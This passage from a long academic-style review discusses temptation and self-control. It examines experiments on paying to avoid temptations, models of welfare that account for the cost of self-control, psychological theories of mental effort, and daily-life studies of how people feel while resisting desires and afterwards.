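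This is better evidence of a cost than the dieters' bids, because it shows people paying to avoid a temptation that they correctly expected to resist. It doesn't completely rule out fear of giving in as the motive. Toussaert estimated how much each of the 43 stood to lose by giving in, and on average the amounts were close to what people paid. Individual estimates didn't match individual payments, which counts against fear, but with so few people she couldn't rule out a strong link between them.

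Some of these people may also have had little to resist. Twenty of the 43 said they had no real interest in the story. They may have wanted it gone for tidiness, or because removing it seemed the sensible answer. The evidence of strain therefore comes mainly from the other 23.

Toussaert looked for signs of this cost in people's performance on the task. Among those with no access to the story, 52 per cent answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32 per cent of those who could choose to read it. People's rankings affected which menu they received, and after she adjusted for this, the gap was about as large but only marginally significant. It was concentrated among people who had planned or expected not to read the story. Toussaert suggests that they had to keep pushing it out of their minds.

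If that is right, it is unclear what people were paying for. Participants without access to the story gave about 0.4 more correct answers, worth about 80 cents, which is more than anyone could offer to have the story removed. Someone who foresaw the distraction would therefore have had enough reason to pay, even if she didn't mind the struggle. The cost of resisting would then be lost earnings rather than discomfort. Toussaert mentions both possibilities and leaves distinguishing them to later work.

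### Information that people would rather not see

In *Temptation to Consume Information*, Roy-Chowdhury (2023) ran a larger version of the experiment with a different temptation. More than 600 American adults could claim a $4 bonus, and 91 per cent did. For a minority of them, taking it cut a donation to charity by $15. The next day they could pay between 25 cents and a dollar to open a virtual envelope and find out whether they had cost the charity money. What they learned could not change the outcome. Before leaving on the first day, they ranked having no envelope, being able to choose whether to open one, and having it opened automatically. They had to complete a small chore to confirm each preference, so that people who were indifferent would say so.

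Forty-nine per cent of participants preferred not to know and also preferred not to be offered the envelope. Most of them, 38 per cent of the whole sample, still ranked having the choice above having the envelope opened automatically, as Gul and Pesendorfer's woman would. Of this smaller group, 43 per cent would also pay to avoid being offered the envelope. Roy-Chowdhury gave half of the participants the choice regardless of their rankings, and only 3 per cent of those who had wanted to avoid the choice opened the envelope.

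So people again asked for protection from a temptation they hardly ever gave in to. But when they explained their rankings, they divided about equally between the two accounts. Some seemed to want to avoid the unpleasantness of the choice, like the participant who wrote "I'd rather not know and not have to make the decision." The others seemed worried that they would open the envelope. People can fear an outcome that rarely happens, so a low rate of giving in doesn't show that fear of giving in played no part.

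Roy-Chowdhury also tried to measure the strain of resisting directly, by timing how long people took to decide about the envelope. Among those who had wanted to avoid the offer, people who took ten seconds longer had been willing to pay about 70 per cent more the day before. This is suggestive, but time is a poor measure of strain. The largest group among those who wanted the envelope removed took 13 seconds on average, while people who preferred not to know but had no objection to the offer took 16. Participants who had asked to keep the choice were among the slowest, taking up to 26 seconds, and Roy-Chowdhury thinks they were simply unsure what they wanted.

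The temptation is also unusual. Several participants wrote that an offer of the envelope would prolong their guilt about taking the bonus. A person can dislike being reminded of that guilt without having any urge to open the envelope, and this dislike would also lead her to pay to avoid an offer she expects to refuse.

### People who wanted to keep the temptation

Gul and Pesendorfer's model rules out people who rank having a choice above either option alone, because that ranking violates Set Betweenness. In Toussaert's experiment, 25 of the 120 participants ranked having the choice to read a story first, having no access to it second and having certain access last. They preferred not to read the story but wanted to be able to. Only three of them guessed that a similar person would read it, and only two of the 21 who were then given the choice read it.

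People who value successful resistance, if there are any, would be in this group. A person who is proud of sticking to a boring task while a good story is a click away loses that satisfaction if the experimenter removes the story. But someone else might rank the menus this way because she likes being free to choose, and she would want the choice even if the story didn't tempt her at all. Ji cites experiments in which people valued the right to decide for more than what it got them. She might also be keeping her options open in case the task became unbearable. Or she may not care much, and have put the choice first because it seemed the safest answer.

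Payments give some support to the last of these explanations. Only 10 of the 25 would give up any money or time to have the choice instead of no access, and the average offer was 7 cents. When Toussaert reclassified everyone by what they would pay, the group changed in make-up and shrank to 13 people, or 11 per cent, which is not significantly more than the 8 per cent that random ranking would produce. Five of the 13 guessed that a similar person would read the story, so they may have wanted the choice in order to use it. The other eight, out of 120 participants, would pay to keep the story available and expected not to read it.

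The group that wanted the story removed also shrank when payments counted, from 43 to 28, but it was still about three times as large as chance would produce. Refusing to pay a few cents is weak evidence that someone has no preference, and the same standard should apply to both groups. Toussaert's experiment therefore gives good evidence that some people want to avoid temptations they can resist, and little evidence that others seek them out.

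The envelope experiment gives no more support to the idea that people value resisting. Eight per cent of Roy-Chowdhury's participants ranked the choice first and automatic opening last, which is again the proportion that random ranking would produce. Of the 19 who then had the choice, three paid to open the envelope, and as a group they took over 21 seconds to decide. They seem more likely to have been undecided than to have enjoyed refusing. But both experiments were poor tests of whether people take pride in resisting, because few people would think better of themselves for ignoring a stranger's anecdote or refusing to find out whether they had harmed a charity.

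### When the choice of menu is itself tempting

All of these experiments treat a person's ranking of menus as her considered view of them. Noor (2005), in *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference*, objects that temptation may affect the ranking too. A dieter choosing a lunch restaurant in the morning may already be tempted by the idea of a burger, and pick the place that serves burgers although she knows she shouldn't. Noor gives the example of drugs that help people stay off alcohol or heroin. Addicts often say they want the treatment and then fail to keep taking it, perhaps because the prospect of tomorrow's drink or dose tempts them today. If so, someone who refuses commitment may be more troubled by temptation than someone who accepts it.

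Noor's model shows how far this could distort the results. In it, a menu has the pull of its most tempting dish, weakened because the meal lies in the future. Suppose that in the morning this pull is 80 per cent as strong as at lunch. The woman who will resist the burger then ranks the two-dish menu as if it were worth 7 + 0.8 × 3 = 9.4, compared with 10 for the salad alone. She still wants the burger removed, but she will give up only 0.6 to avoid a strain that lowers her welfare by 3. If the burger's pull were 8, she would eat it at lunch, and the two-dish menu would really be worth 4. But in the morning she would rank it at 4 + 0.8 × 8 = 10.4 and choose the restaurant with burgers.

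In both cases an observer who relies on her morning choice will underestimate how much worse off the temptation makes her. The objection explains Toussaert's 25 less well. In this model, as long as the future carries less weight than the present, a person who will resist always has some wish to have the temptation removed. Only someone who will give in can prefer to keep it. Nearly all of the 25 expected to resist, so the objection could explain their preference only if they were wrong about themselves, and 19 of the 21 who had the choice behaved as they had expected.

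Noor proposes to avoid the problem by asking people to choose well in advance. Noor takes the reversals that economists attribute to present bias as a sign that delayed temptations are easier to resist, and concludes that people's choices come closer to what they think best when the options are further off. Toussaert's participants ranked their menus less than an hour before the task, and Roy-Chowdhury's ranked theirs about a day before the offer. If Noor is right, people who ranked the same menus weeks ahead would show a stronger wish for commitment.

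### When the choice of menu has feelings of its own

Distance in time would not remove another difficulty, which Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) call the *non-comparability problem* in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*. When people care about the experience of choosing, they get something different by choosing an option than by having somebody else arrange it for them. Their choices are then a poor guide to what others should do on their behalf.

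Their example, taken from Kőszegi and Rabin, is a woman called Norma who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She splits it equally because she would feel guilty about leaving her friend with nothing. But she is selfish at heart and wishes that someone would take the decision away from her and give her all the money. An economist might try to discover this wish by offering her a choice between dividing the money herself and letting a third party give her all of it. But she would feel responsible for that choice too, so she would turn down the third party and still split the money equally.

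The same problem arises for the woman at lunch if she has feelings about her morning decision itself. When she pays to have the burger removed, she may be pleased with herself for planning ahead. A payment of 3 could then consist of 1 for avoiding the strain and 2 for that satisfaction. If her office canteen stopped serving burgers, she would gain only 1, because she would avoid the strain but have no planning to be pleased about. She might instead be embarrassed to need such help, in which case her payment would understate the strain.

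Kőszegi and Rabin's point that choices from a menu don't show how the menu itself affects the chooser applies here too. If the woman gained 5 points whenever a burger was available, because she liked being tested, she would still order the salad, and nobody could detect the 5 points by watching her eat. Her choice between menus would reveal them only if that earlier choice had no feelings attached. Bernheim and colleagues prove that nobody can test this assumption with standard choice data, or measure welfare from such data without it. In an earlier version of the paper, they point out that a well-known welfare analysis built on Gul and Pesendorfer's model relies on the assumption. They see little reason to accept it, since choosing a restaurant can stir up feelings just as choosing a dish can.

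This makes it hard to use the sums people paid in these experiments to measure the cost, but it does less to undermine the claim that a cost exists. In Toussaert's experiment, the people who were most curious about the story paid the most to have it removed. Feelings about the ranking task could explain this only if curious people also took more satisfaction in planning ahead. That is possible, but strain is the simpler explanation.

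To get around the problem, Bernheim and colleagues asked people how they expected to feel in different situations and used their choices to work out how much each feeling mattered to them. They tried the method on decisions about sharing money, where taking the larger share is roughly equivalent to eating the burger. People expected to be prouder of a fair split if they had chosen it than if a computer had imposed it. But they also expected to be less happy and less satisfied, and on balance the same split was worth more to them when the computer made it. Knowing that they could have had more money lowered their welfare. In this case, pride didn't make up for the discomfort of turning down more money, though greed and guilt about a stranger's share may not work like appetite.

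Feelings about who decides can also have the opposite effect. Bernheim and colleagues surveyed people about measures meant to improve their own behaviour, including higher penalties for early withdrawals from a retirement account. People expected to feel better about such measures, and to benefit more from them, if they could choose whether to take part. The amount a saver would pay to lock her own account may therefore overstate her gain from a law that locked it for her.

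## Why does self-control feel like effort, and is effort always unwelcome?

Some of Toussaert's participants paid to avoid a story that they correctly expected to resist. Their payments suggest that resisting is a burden, but don't show why it feels like effort. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several explanations, and which one is right affects how strain counts towards welfare. If resisting uses up something that a person needs later, strain accompanies a real loss, but if strain only reflects the value of what she gives up, subtracting both may count the same loss twice.

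### A supply that runs out

The best-known explanation is that self-control draws on a limited supply of mental energy, an idea the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues named *ego depletion* in 1998. Researchers usually tested it by giving people two unrelated tasks in a row. *The Sense of Effort* (Székely and Michael, 2020) describes an experiment in which some participants had to avoid common letters while writing. Afterwards, they were worse at recalling strings of digits in reverse order than participants who had written freely. Some researchers thought the supply was glucose, the sugar that fuels the brain.

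The theory has not held up well. When Hagger and colleagues tried to repeat the effect in many laboratories in 2016, the results cast considerable doubt on it. Székely and Michael add that the brain's energy use rises by perhaps 1 per cent during a demanding task, and that people try harder and perform better when the reward goes up. If they had run out of fuel, a bigger reward shouldn't have helped. Raio and Glimcher's dieters, whose bids stayed level through half an hour beside a tempting food, showed no sign of running low either.

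In *When do we experience effort?* (2026), the neuroscientist Eleanor Holton and the philosopher Richard Holton see more promise in a newer version of the idea. They cite a finding by Wiehler and colleagues that mental work makes glutamate, a chemical that brain cells release, build up outside the cells until the brain can recycle it, for example during sleep. This could explain why people are less willing to exert themselves after a strenuous day. But the build-up was linked to how willing people were to take on certain tasks, not to how much effort they felt.

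The failed replications also weaken one reason for treating resistance as a welfare loss, the worry that resisting a burger at lunch leaves less willpower for dinner. A milder version of depletion may still be true. Székely and Michael describe a theory in which people pace themselves like marathon runners, saving effort they may want later. On that theory, someone who gives in at dinner has decided, perhaps without noticing, that resisting is no longer worth the effort.

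### The value of what else one could be doing

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, explained effort as the result of a calculation rather than of a limited supply of willpower. In their model, the brain can apply concentration and control to only a few things at once, so using them for one task means giving up their next-best use. The brain therefore weighs the benefits of continuing against what it gives up, and people experience the result as effort. The feeling is unpleasant, which motivates them to turn their attention elsewhere.

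People can always daydream instead of concentrating on a task. *Feeling the force*, a study of mental effort over a simulated workday, explains that a hard memory task leaves less room for daydreaming than an easy one, so it has a higher opportunity cost and should feel more effortful. If the reward for the task is fixed, carrying on becomes less worthwhile as time passes, and people should start to put in less effort. The theory also explains why a bigger reward improves performance, since it makes the alternatives less attractive by comparison.

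Székely and Michael extend the theory to cover effort that feels good. In their account, the brain weighs all the expected costs of a mental activity, including opportunity costs, against its expected benefits. The effort feels unpleasant if the costs are greater and rewarding if the benefits are, which is why people happily spend a Sunday afternoon on a difficult crossword.

This theory seems to make the wrong prediction about temptation. The woman at lunch resists the burger because the salad is better for her, so the benefits exceed the costs and resisting ought to feel pleasant. Székely and Michael suggest that the brain estimates benefits from rough cues, shaped by evolution and past rewards, which are an imperfect guide to what is good for people now. Learning something new may register as a benefit, while a slightly lower risk of heart disease in thirty years may not. If that is why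 resisting feels bad, the feeling is a poor measure of whether resisting is worthwhile.

Holton and Holton reject the idea that effort measures cost. They imagine someone who reads a difficult book for her book club when she could be watching television. The book is worth 10 to her and the television 5, and reading takes effort. Half an hour later she is enjoying the book so much that it is worth 15, and reading no longer takes effort, although the television is still worth 5. So the effort seems to depend on how the two options compare. In their second example, someone is cycling up a steep hill to a party. On the way she hears that good friends will be there, and then that Beyoncé has turned up. The party's value rises from 10 to 15 to 1,000, but the hill is still hard work. Here the effort seems to depend on the cost of pedalling, however large the benefit. They conclude that no single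 notion of cost fits both cases.

They also point out that people can ignore many drawbacks of an action without effort. A child who watches television instead of doing his homework knows that his teacher will tell him off tomorrow. This may influence him, but he doesn't have to struggle against the thought to keep watching, whereas he does have to struggle against boredom and tiredness to keep working.

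In their own account, people feel effort when they resist a signal, such as hunger, pain, fatigue or a craving, that pushes them towards a particular behaviour. One of their examples is the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait fifteen minutes for two. In videos of the test, one child picks up the marshmallow, sniffs it mournfully, throws it down and covers her eyes. On this account, the woman at lunch feels effort because she is holding back an urge to eat. If her friend tells such a good story that she forgets about the burger, the effort stops, even though the burger would taste just as good.

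### Counting one thing twice

If strain is only an estimate of what a person is giving up, subtracting it from her welfare may be a mistake. Suppose the burger's commitment utility of 4 consists of 3 points for the pleasure of eating it and 1 point for everything else, after allowing for the damage to her diet. The salad's 10 points all come from health and nourishment. If she eats the salad instead of the burger, she gains 9 points of health and nourishment and loses 3 points of pleasure, so she is 6 points better off.

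Suppose the strain she feels is her brain's estimate of the pleasure she is missing, so that it also comes to 3. Subtracting those 3 points as well would count the same pleasure twice and make her gain from resisting appear to be only 3. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula gives this result, with resisting scored at 7 and giving in at 4.

They have a good defence against the charge of double-counting, because they infer the 3 points lost to self-control from how she ranks menus, not from how the burger tastes. If she has no fear of giving in but would still give up 3 points to eat in a vegetarian restaurant, where she misses the same pleasure, she must be trying to avoid something other than the missed pleasure. The charge has more force against someone who has no such evidence and assumes that strain must be a further loss because the burger was so tempting.

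In the opportunity-cost theory, resisting the burger can also cause a real loss by taking her attention away from its next-best use. This loss is separate from the pleasure of the burger and from any unpleasant feeling. Suppose that resisting makes her lose track of what her friend is saying and spoils a conversation worth 1 point. She would have followed the conversation in a vegetarian restaurant, so the lunch with the burger on the menu should score 9 instead of 10. The mistakes that may have cost Toussaert's participants money would be the same kind of loss. But if the strain is only an estimate of this loss, one should subtract either the spoiled conversation or the strain, not both.

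A strong reply to all of this is that a signal can itself hurt. Pain often warns people of injury, but someone with a broken leg suffers from the pain as well as from the break. A painkiller makes her better off even though it does nothing for the bone, so the pain counts as a separate harm. In the same way, the woman might lose something by missing the burger and something more by feeling bad about it. Kurzban and colleagues themselves describe mental effort as aversive, and in their theory the feeling motivates people to withdraw from a task. Their theory explains why strain hurts, so it would be odd to use it as evidence that strain does no harm.

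Holton and Holton doubt that effort is like pain in every respect. They think of pain as a signal, but suspect that the experience of effort may have no function and may just be a by-product of resisting other signals. If so, strain could still be just as unpleasant, but it would not be an estimate of anything, and the double-counting argument would fail at the first step.

If the reply is right, the unpleasantness of strain need not match the value of anything she gives up. It might be 1 point or 5, and finding out would require measuring how bad the struggle felt. Asking her how much effort she made may not be enough. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people doing a demanding memory task rated how much effort it required and how uncomfortable they were. Changes in the two ratings had a correlation of 0.46, so each accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Effort ratings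 tended to fall during the task while discomfort rose. Discomfort, but not effort, also predicted whether people were willing to repeat the task.

### Does mental effort feel bad?

Because people avoid effort, economists and neuroscientists usually infer that it is unpleasant. David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, looked for more direct evidence in people's reports. They combined data from 125 articles, covering 170 samples, 358 tasks and 4,670 people. The tasks ranged from sorting sounds to navigating a virtual Paris railway station, and the participants included fighter pilots in a simulator and surgeons operating on patients.

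After each task, participants had filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a widely used questionnaire about how demanding a task is. David and colleagues used two of its questions, both answered on a scale from 0 to 100. The first was how hard participants had to work to reach their level of performance. The second was how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they were. This is the questionnaire's frustration item, which David and colleagues treat as a measure of unpleasant feeling.

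Tasks that took more effort were more frustrating. For each extra point of effort, average frustration was 0.85 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). Most of the tasks were not very frustrating, though, and the average frustration score was about 35, well below the middle of the scale.

David and colleagues expected the link between effort and frustration to be weaker for people who had often been rewarded for mental work and for tasks that give people variety, feedback or some control. They tested 15 such features of the tasks and participants, and only region made a significant difference. The link was weaker in studies from Asia than in those from Europe and North America, though still clear. They speculate that long hours of schoolwork may have made effort less unpleasant for Asian participants, but the words in the questionnaire may also have different connotations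 in different languages. They conclude from the overall pattern that mental effort is inherently aversive.

That conclusion goes further than the data. Each data point is the average for a group of people doing one task, so the 0.85 describes how tasks differ. It doesn't show that the surgeon who concentrates hardest during an operation is the most frustrated, although David and colleagues cite earlier studies that found such a link within individuals. Most participants also received the same payment however demanding their task was. People with harder tasks may have been annoyed at earning so little for so much work, and David and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. They also can't rule out that people who felt frustrated inferred that their task was hard.

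Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, raise two further objections. They argue that the question about effort measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely people think. Someone who says she had to work very hard may mean that she kept failing at the task, which would understandably be frustrating. They also doubt whether the studies included thinking that people had chosen to do, such as working on a puzzle for fun. Theories of intrinsic motivation predict that in such cases more effort is associated with less unpleasantness.

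David and colleagues partly anticipated the second objection in their original paper. They reasoned that if motivation mattered, effort should have been less unpleasant in tasks that let people make their own decisions, and it was not. But one of their examples of a high-control task is a driving simulation in which participants could pick their route. The objection still stands, because choosing a route in somebody else's experiment is very different from choosing to do a puzzle.

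The first objection also has good support. In *Measuring subjective mental effort as an aversive and enjoyable phenomenon* (2025), 902 people in two studies read difficult passages and answered separate questions about the effort the passages demanded and the effort they had invested. Demanded effort was associated with unpleasant feelings and mental tiredness, while invested effort was associated with pleasant feelings and motivation. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* describes a similar contrast between effort that a task requires and effort that a person gives freely, and suggests that a sense of control may explain it.

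These correlations don't show that investing effort makes people feel good, because a reader who likes a passage will probably put more effort into it. They do show that how people say they feel about effort depends on whether they are asked about the effort a task demands or the effort they choose to invest. The meta-analysis is strong evidence that people dislike tasks that make them work hard, but much weaker evidence about how they feel when they decide to try harder at something they care about.

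### Why people sometimes choose effort

Millions of people play chess, which is puzzling if mental effort always feels bad. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) named this the effort paradox. People and other animals tend to choose the easier option when the rewards are similar, but people also value some things more because they worked hard for them. In an update, *Effort paradox redux* (2025), Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders suggest that effort may need to both deter and motivate people for them to pursue their goals well and grow as people.

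David and colleagues reply that people play chess despite the effort, not because of it. Chess offers victories, rating points and a feeling of competence, which for many players outweigh the unpleasantness of thinking hard. Someone who says she enjoys chess may therefore enjoy everything about it except the effort.

The reply depends on separating effort from its products, and some products are easier to separate than others. A prize is just as valuable to someone who wins because her opponent fails to turn up. But she cannot have the satisfaction of out-thinking a strong opponent without the effort of thinking. That satisfaction is compatible with David and colleagues' claim that the effort itself feels bad, but it still matters when deciding whether to spare people an effort, because it would be lost too. The salad's health benefits are like the prize, since the woman gets them in either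 restaurant, but any satisfaction she takes in having resisted the burger depends on the burger being available.

Some evidence that people value effort comes from training. The psychologist Robert Eisenberger argued that if effort regularly leads to reward, effort becomes rewarding in its own right. In one of his experiments in 1979, five rats had to run back and forth along an alley five times for each reward, and five others only once. The rats that had run further then worked harder at a different task, pressing a lever. David and colleagues write that Clay and colleagues (2022) and Lin and colleagues (2024) found support for the same principle in studies of mental effort in people.

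This research shows that people and animals can become more willing to exert effort, but it is weaker evidence that they enjoy it. David and colleagues point out that Eisenberger's review of about 100 such studies looked only at behaviour. A rat that has learned to expect food after hard work may work hard and still dislike it. Székely and Michael propose a better test, which is whether people who have had this training prefer a hard version of a task to an easy one when both bring the same reward.

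People who choose hard tasks may find them easier than others do. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, participants repeatedly chose between an easy and a more difficult task, and overall they strongly preferred the easy one. Some occasionally chose the difficult task, especially when it offered more reward, and it tended to slow these participants down less. Their choices don't necessarily show that they liked effort, since the task may have required less of it from them.

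In *Do people really avoid effort?*, André and colleagues (2026) argue that people avoid wasted effort, and that effort itself is a neutral cost, like spending money. André supports this with research on children in Neuroscience News' *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion*. Ten-month-old babies who had watched an adult persevere with a difficult task tried harder to solve a problem themselves. At about six, children smile more after succeeding at something difficult than at something easy. André thinks neither would happen if effort were inherently unpleasant.

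It seems hasty to conclude that children like difficulty. A baby can persist at something unpleasant because an adult's example suggests that it will pay off, and a six-year-old who smiles after a success may be pleased that the hard part is over. The smiles are better evidence that difficulty makes success more valuable than that children like the difficulty itself.

André's account also poses a problem for anyone who wants to defend struggling against temptation. She says that people and animals prefer the least effortful option only when the rewards are exactly equal. They are equal in the lunch case, where the woman eats the same salad either way. If nothing else is at stake, she could have saved herself the effort of resisting. To explain why she might want the burger to be there, one has to find something she gains by resisting it.

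People may also choose effort because the alternative is dull. Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht, in *Do humans prefer cognitive effort over doing nothing* (2023), set out to compare people's wish to avoid mental effort with their dislike of having nothing to do. André reports that in several studies people preferred being active to being passive, and that busy people were happier than idle ones even when they had no choice about being busy. David and colleagues tested whether very low effort, like very high effort, was unpleasant, and found no clear sign that it was. But all their tasks required some mental effort, so they could not compare effort with idleness.

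Boredom is a good reason to do a crossword, but it is rarely a reason to face a temptation. The woman at lunch has food and company in both restaurants, so she would still have plenty to do without the burger.

Effort may also make an activity more meaningful, as Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht report in *Experimental Evidence That Exerting Effort Increases Meaning* (2025). Bijleveld, who co-wrote the meta-analysis and believes that effort is inherently unpleasant, agrees that it adds meaning. "If you work hard on something, it becomes more meaningful," he said in an article from Radboud University, where he works. An activity can be both unpleasant and meaningful. A person who cares only about how she feels would have reason to avoid it, but someone who also wants a meaningful life might not.

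One reason for caution is that people justify unpleasant effort afterwards. They may infer that a goal they suffered for must have been very valuable to them, since otherwise they would not have bothered. David and colleagues mention this as one way unpleasant effort could make people value its results more. If this is what produces the meaning, someone who struggled for a pointless goal might also find the struggle meaningful, and it is doubtful whether that would be good for her. But a person might also be right that her effort connected her more closely with what she achieved, and a higher rating of meaning doesn't show which explanation is correct.

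### From mental tasks to temptation

Hardly any of this research is about temptation. David and colleagues excluded tasks that consisted only of physical exercise, and in their examples people had to steer, operate, search or sort. The woman at lunch has no difficult problem to solve, because she already knows which dish to order and only has to order it.

There is reason to think the two kinds of effort are closely related. William James wrote in 1880 that people feel mental effort when they have to resolve an inner conflict, such as when getting out of bed on a cold morning. Many laboratory tasks create a small conflict of this kind. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word such as "blue" in red letters and have to name the colour of the letters, which means holding back the urge to read the word. Holton and Holton think this effort has the same source as the effort of resisting a marshmallow,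 because both involve resisting an impulse.

In a Stroop task, the urge to read "blue" lasts a moment and involves little feeling, whereas a craving can be intense and can last as long as the food is in sight. Someone who resists a craving may therefore suffer more than someone who does a Stroop task, even if both report the same effort. She may also be hungry, which is unpleasant whether or not she resists. We can't use the 0.85 from the meta-analysis to work out how bad she feels.

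The benefits that make mental effort attractive may also be smaller when someone resists temptation. A chess player learns, improves and sometimes wins. Székely and Michael expect effort to be most pleasant when people are gathering information, learning, planning, finding their way or staying alert. Resisting a burger involves little of this, except perhaps staying alert. Few people also seek out cravings the way they seek out chess games, and Toussaert's experiment produced little evidence that people want to keep temptations they expect to resist. The popularity of chess and crosswords is therefore weak evidence that people value the struggle with temptation.

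The contrast between demanded and invested effort may carry over better. A man whose doctor put him on a diet he never wanted may feel that the burger forces him to make an effort, while a woman who chose her diet and is glad she did may feel that the effort is her own. If the findings about reading difficult passages apply to them, he will find resisting more unpleasant than she does, even if they crave the burger equally and both order the salad.

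## How do people feel while they resist and afterwards?

We can learn little from laboratory studies of mental effort about how bad it feels to turn down a burger. Psychologists and economists have therefore asked people about their desires and moods in daily life. They ask how people feel at the time, how they feel about an episode afterwards, and how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole. The answers can differ. The woman at lunch might be miserable while her friend eats a burger, glad by mid-afternoon that she ordered the salad, and as satisfied with her life as she was the day before.

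### Recording temptation in daily life

In *experience sampling*, people carry a device that prompts them at random moments to report what they are doing and feeling. Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues used this method in *Everyday Temptations* (2012) with 205 adults, mostly students, in and around the German city of Würzburg. The devices prompted them seven times a day for a week to report any desire they were feeling or had felt in the past half-hour. They rated how strong the desire was and how much it conflicted with their goals, and said whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it.

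Participants reported 7,827 desires, most often for food, sleep or something to drink. About 47 per cent of the desires conflicted at least mildly with another goal, and 20 per cent conflicted quite or very strongly. People tried to resist 42 per cent of their desires. They acted on 17 per cent of those they tried to resist and 70 per cent of the rest. Even when they tried to resist a desire they rated "irresistible", they acted on it only about a quarter of the time.

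Successful resistance therefore seems to be an ordinary part of most people's week, so even a small effect on welfare could add up. But the figures probably exaggerate how often it happens. People also failed to act on 30 per cent of the desires they didn't resist, presumably because they had no opportunity, and some of the desires they resisted would have gone unsatisfied for the same reason.

With experience sampling, people hardly have to rely on memory. But each prompt records only one moment of an episode, so it can't show how someone's feelings change from the first craving to an hour later. The questions also have to be brief. Hofmann and colleagues asked whether people had resisted, but not how hard it was.

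In *day reconstruction*, people instead look back on the previous day, divide it into episodes and answer questions about each one. *Self-control failures, as judged by themselves* (Lades and Delaney, 2024) used this method with 248 people at a British university, who reported 3,676 desires. The method covers a whole day and asks less of participants, which makes large surveys easier. It also depends more on memory, and each mood rating has to cover a whole episode. These participants reported about 12 episodes a day, so many episodes must have lasted an hour or more, and a single rating could cover resisting a snack, eating it and regretting it.

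Neither method can show by itself that resisting makes people feel better or worse, because people aren't randomly assigned to face temptations or to resist them. A student with a deadline may feel stressed, want to watch television and try not to, and the deadline could explain all three. Lades and Delaney add that a bad mood may lead people to give in, rather than result from it.

### Resisting and giving in compared

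The best everyday evidence about strain comes from *What's So Great About Self-Control?*, in which Milyavskaya and Inzlicht measured how hard people were trying to resist. They prompted first-year students at McGill University five times a day for a week. When the students had a desire, they rated its strength, how much it conflicted with their goals, how hard they had tried to resist it and how mentally exhausted they were. Students felt more exhausted than usual when they were trying harder than usual to resist. They also felt more exhausted when the temptation was stronger, even after the researchers adjusted for effort. Both effects were small and similar in size.

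So being tempted may be tiring whether or not one resists. In that case, the woman at lunch can't escape all of the discomfort by ordering the burger, but she might avoid it altogether by eating at a vegetarian restaurant. Tiredness could also strengthen the temptation, since a tired person may find a burger harder to ignore.

In a further analysis of the Würzburg reports, published in 2013, psychologists found that people gained considerably less happiness at the time from acting on a desire that conflicted with their goals than from acting on one that didn't. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for guilt, pride and regret. A dieter may enjoy a burger less than her friend does because she already feels guilty while she eats it.

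People also felt regret after resisting. Average regret was 0.96 when people didn't act on a temptation and 0.87 when they did, which was not a significant difference. When a desire conflicted with nothing, average regret was only 0.17 if people acted on it but 0.76 if they didn't. Most of the regret after resisting may therefore have been about the missed pleasure, not the struggle.

Lades and Delaney's results allow a rougher comparison of whole episodes. They asked people how happy they had been and how much they had enjoyed themselves, and combined the answers into a score for positive feelings from 0 to 6. They scored negative feelings the same way, using frustration, anger and stress. The table adds up their estimates to show how an episode with one desire differed from an otherwise similar episode with none.

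| What happened to the desire | Positive feelings | Negative feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on without trying to resist | −0.03 | +0.07 |
| Not acted on | −0.57 | +0.33 |
| Acted on after trying to resist | −0.48 | +0.26 |

People who tried to resist and then gave in felt only slightly better than people who didn't act on their desire. Both groups felt worse than people who had no desire or who satisfied one without a struggle. Some of the people who didn't act on a desire hadn't tried to resist it, but people had resisted 71 per cent of the desires they didn't act on.

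The drop of 0.57 includes the disappointment of an unsatisfied desire and whatever was unpleasant about the situation, so it doesn't measure strain alone. About a third of the desires people successfully resisted were desires to sleep. A student who stays awake through a dull lecture may feel bad because she is tired and bored, and she would feel much the same if she were in no danger of falling asleep.

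Lades and Delaney also looked at each type of desire separately. When people wanted leisure and didn't try to resist, their positive feelings were 1.13 points higher if they acted on the desire. When they did try to resist, giving in made no difference. The pattern was similar for sleep and work but unclear for the other 11 types of desire, including food. With so many comparisons, a few would look significant by chance, and Lades and Delaney present the analysis as exploratory.

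Giving in to temptation probably does bring some pleasure. Wenzel and colleagues pooled four studies that followed 559 people through their daily lives. People felt better when they acted on a desire, even if it conflicted strongly with a goal, though the improvement was about a third smaller than when there was little conflict.

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a woman who gives in and orders the burger incurs no self-control cost. In daily life, people who give in often seem to struggle first and feel guilty afterwards, so they suffer some of the discomfort of resisting without the benefits. Because the model describes choices rather than feelings, this doesn't refute it, but the unhappiness of people who are resisting isn't direct evidence for it either.

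### Guilt and pride after the choice

How people feel after a choice depends on how hard it was to make, as well as on what they chose. *Spoiling the Pleasure of Success* (Becker, Jostmann and colleagues, 2019) reports five studies of decisions between healthy and unhealthy food, using imagined situations, real choices and experience sampling. People who had felt more conflict or difficulty reported more guilt and regret and less satisfaction with their choice, even when they had chosen the healthy food. A woman who struggled before ordering a salad may therefore be less happy with her order than one who chose it without hesitation.

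Becker and colleagues also found that people who had felt more conflict were less likely to make the same choice again. Bénabou and Tirole expect a success to encourage further effort, but this finding suggests that a hard-won success can also discourage it. The person may remember that she succeeded, but also that she didn't enjoy it.

Pride, by contrast, had no link with conflict in the first three studies. In the last two, people who had felt more conflict could be prouder of a healthy choice, but only if they first thought of the choice as an act of self-control. Otherwise, the woman who ate the salad may wonder whether she should have had the burger.

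This may help explain why other researchers have found so much pride. Andrade and Hoyle's participants, like those of Kotabe and colleagues, were already thinking about self-control when they reported their feelings. People may report more pride when asked "How did you feel after resisting?" than when asked "How do you feel about your lunch?" The pride may still be real, since a woman who resisted may have had good reason to be proud all along and only noticed when someone asked. But how much pride to add to her score then depends on whether she ever thinks about her lunch in terms of resisting temptation.

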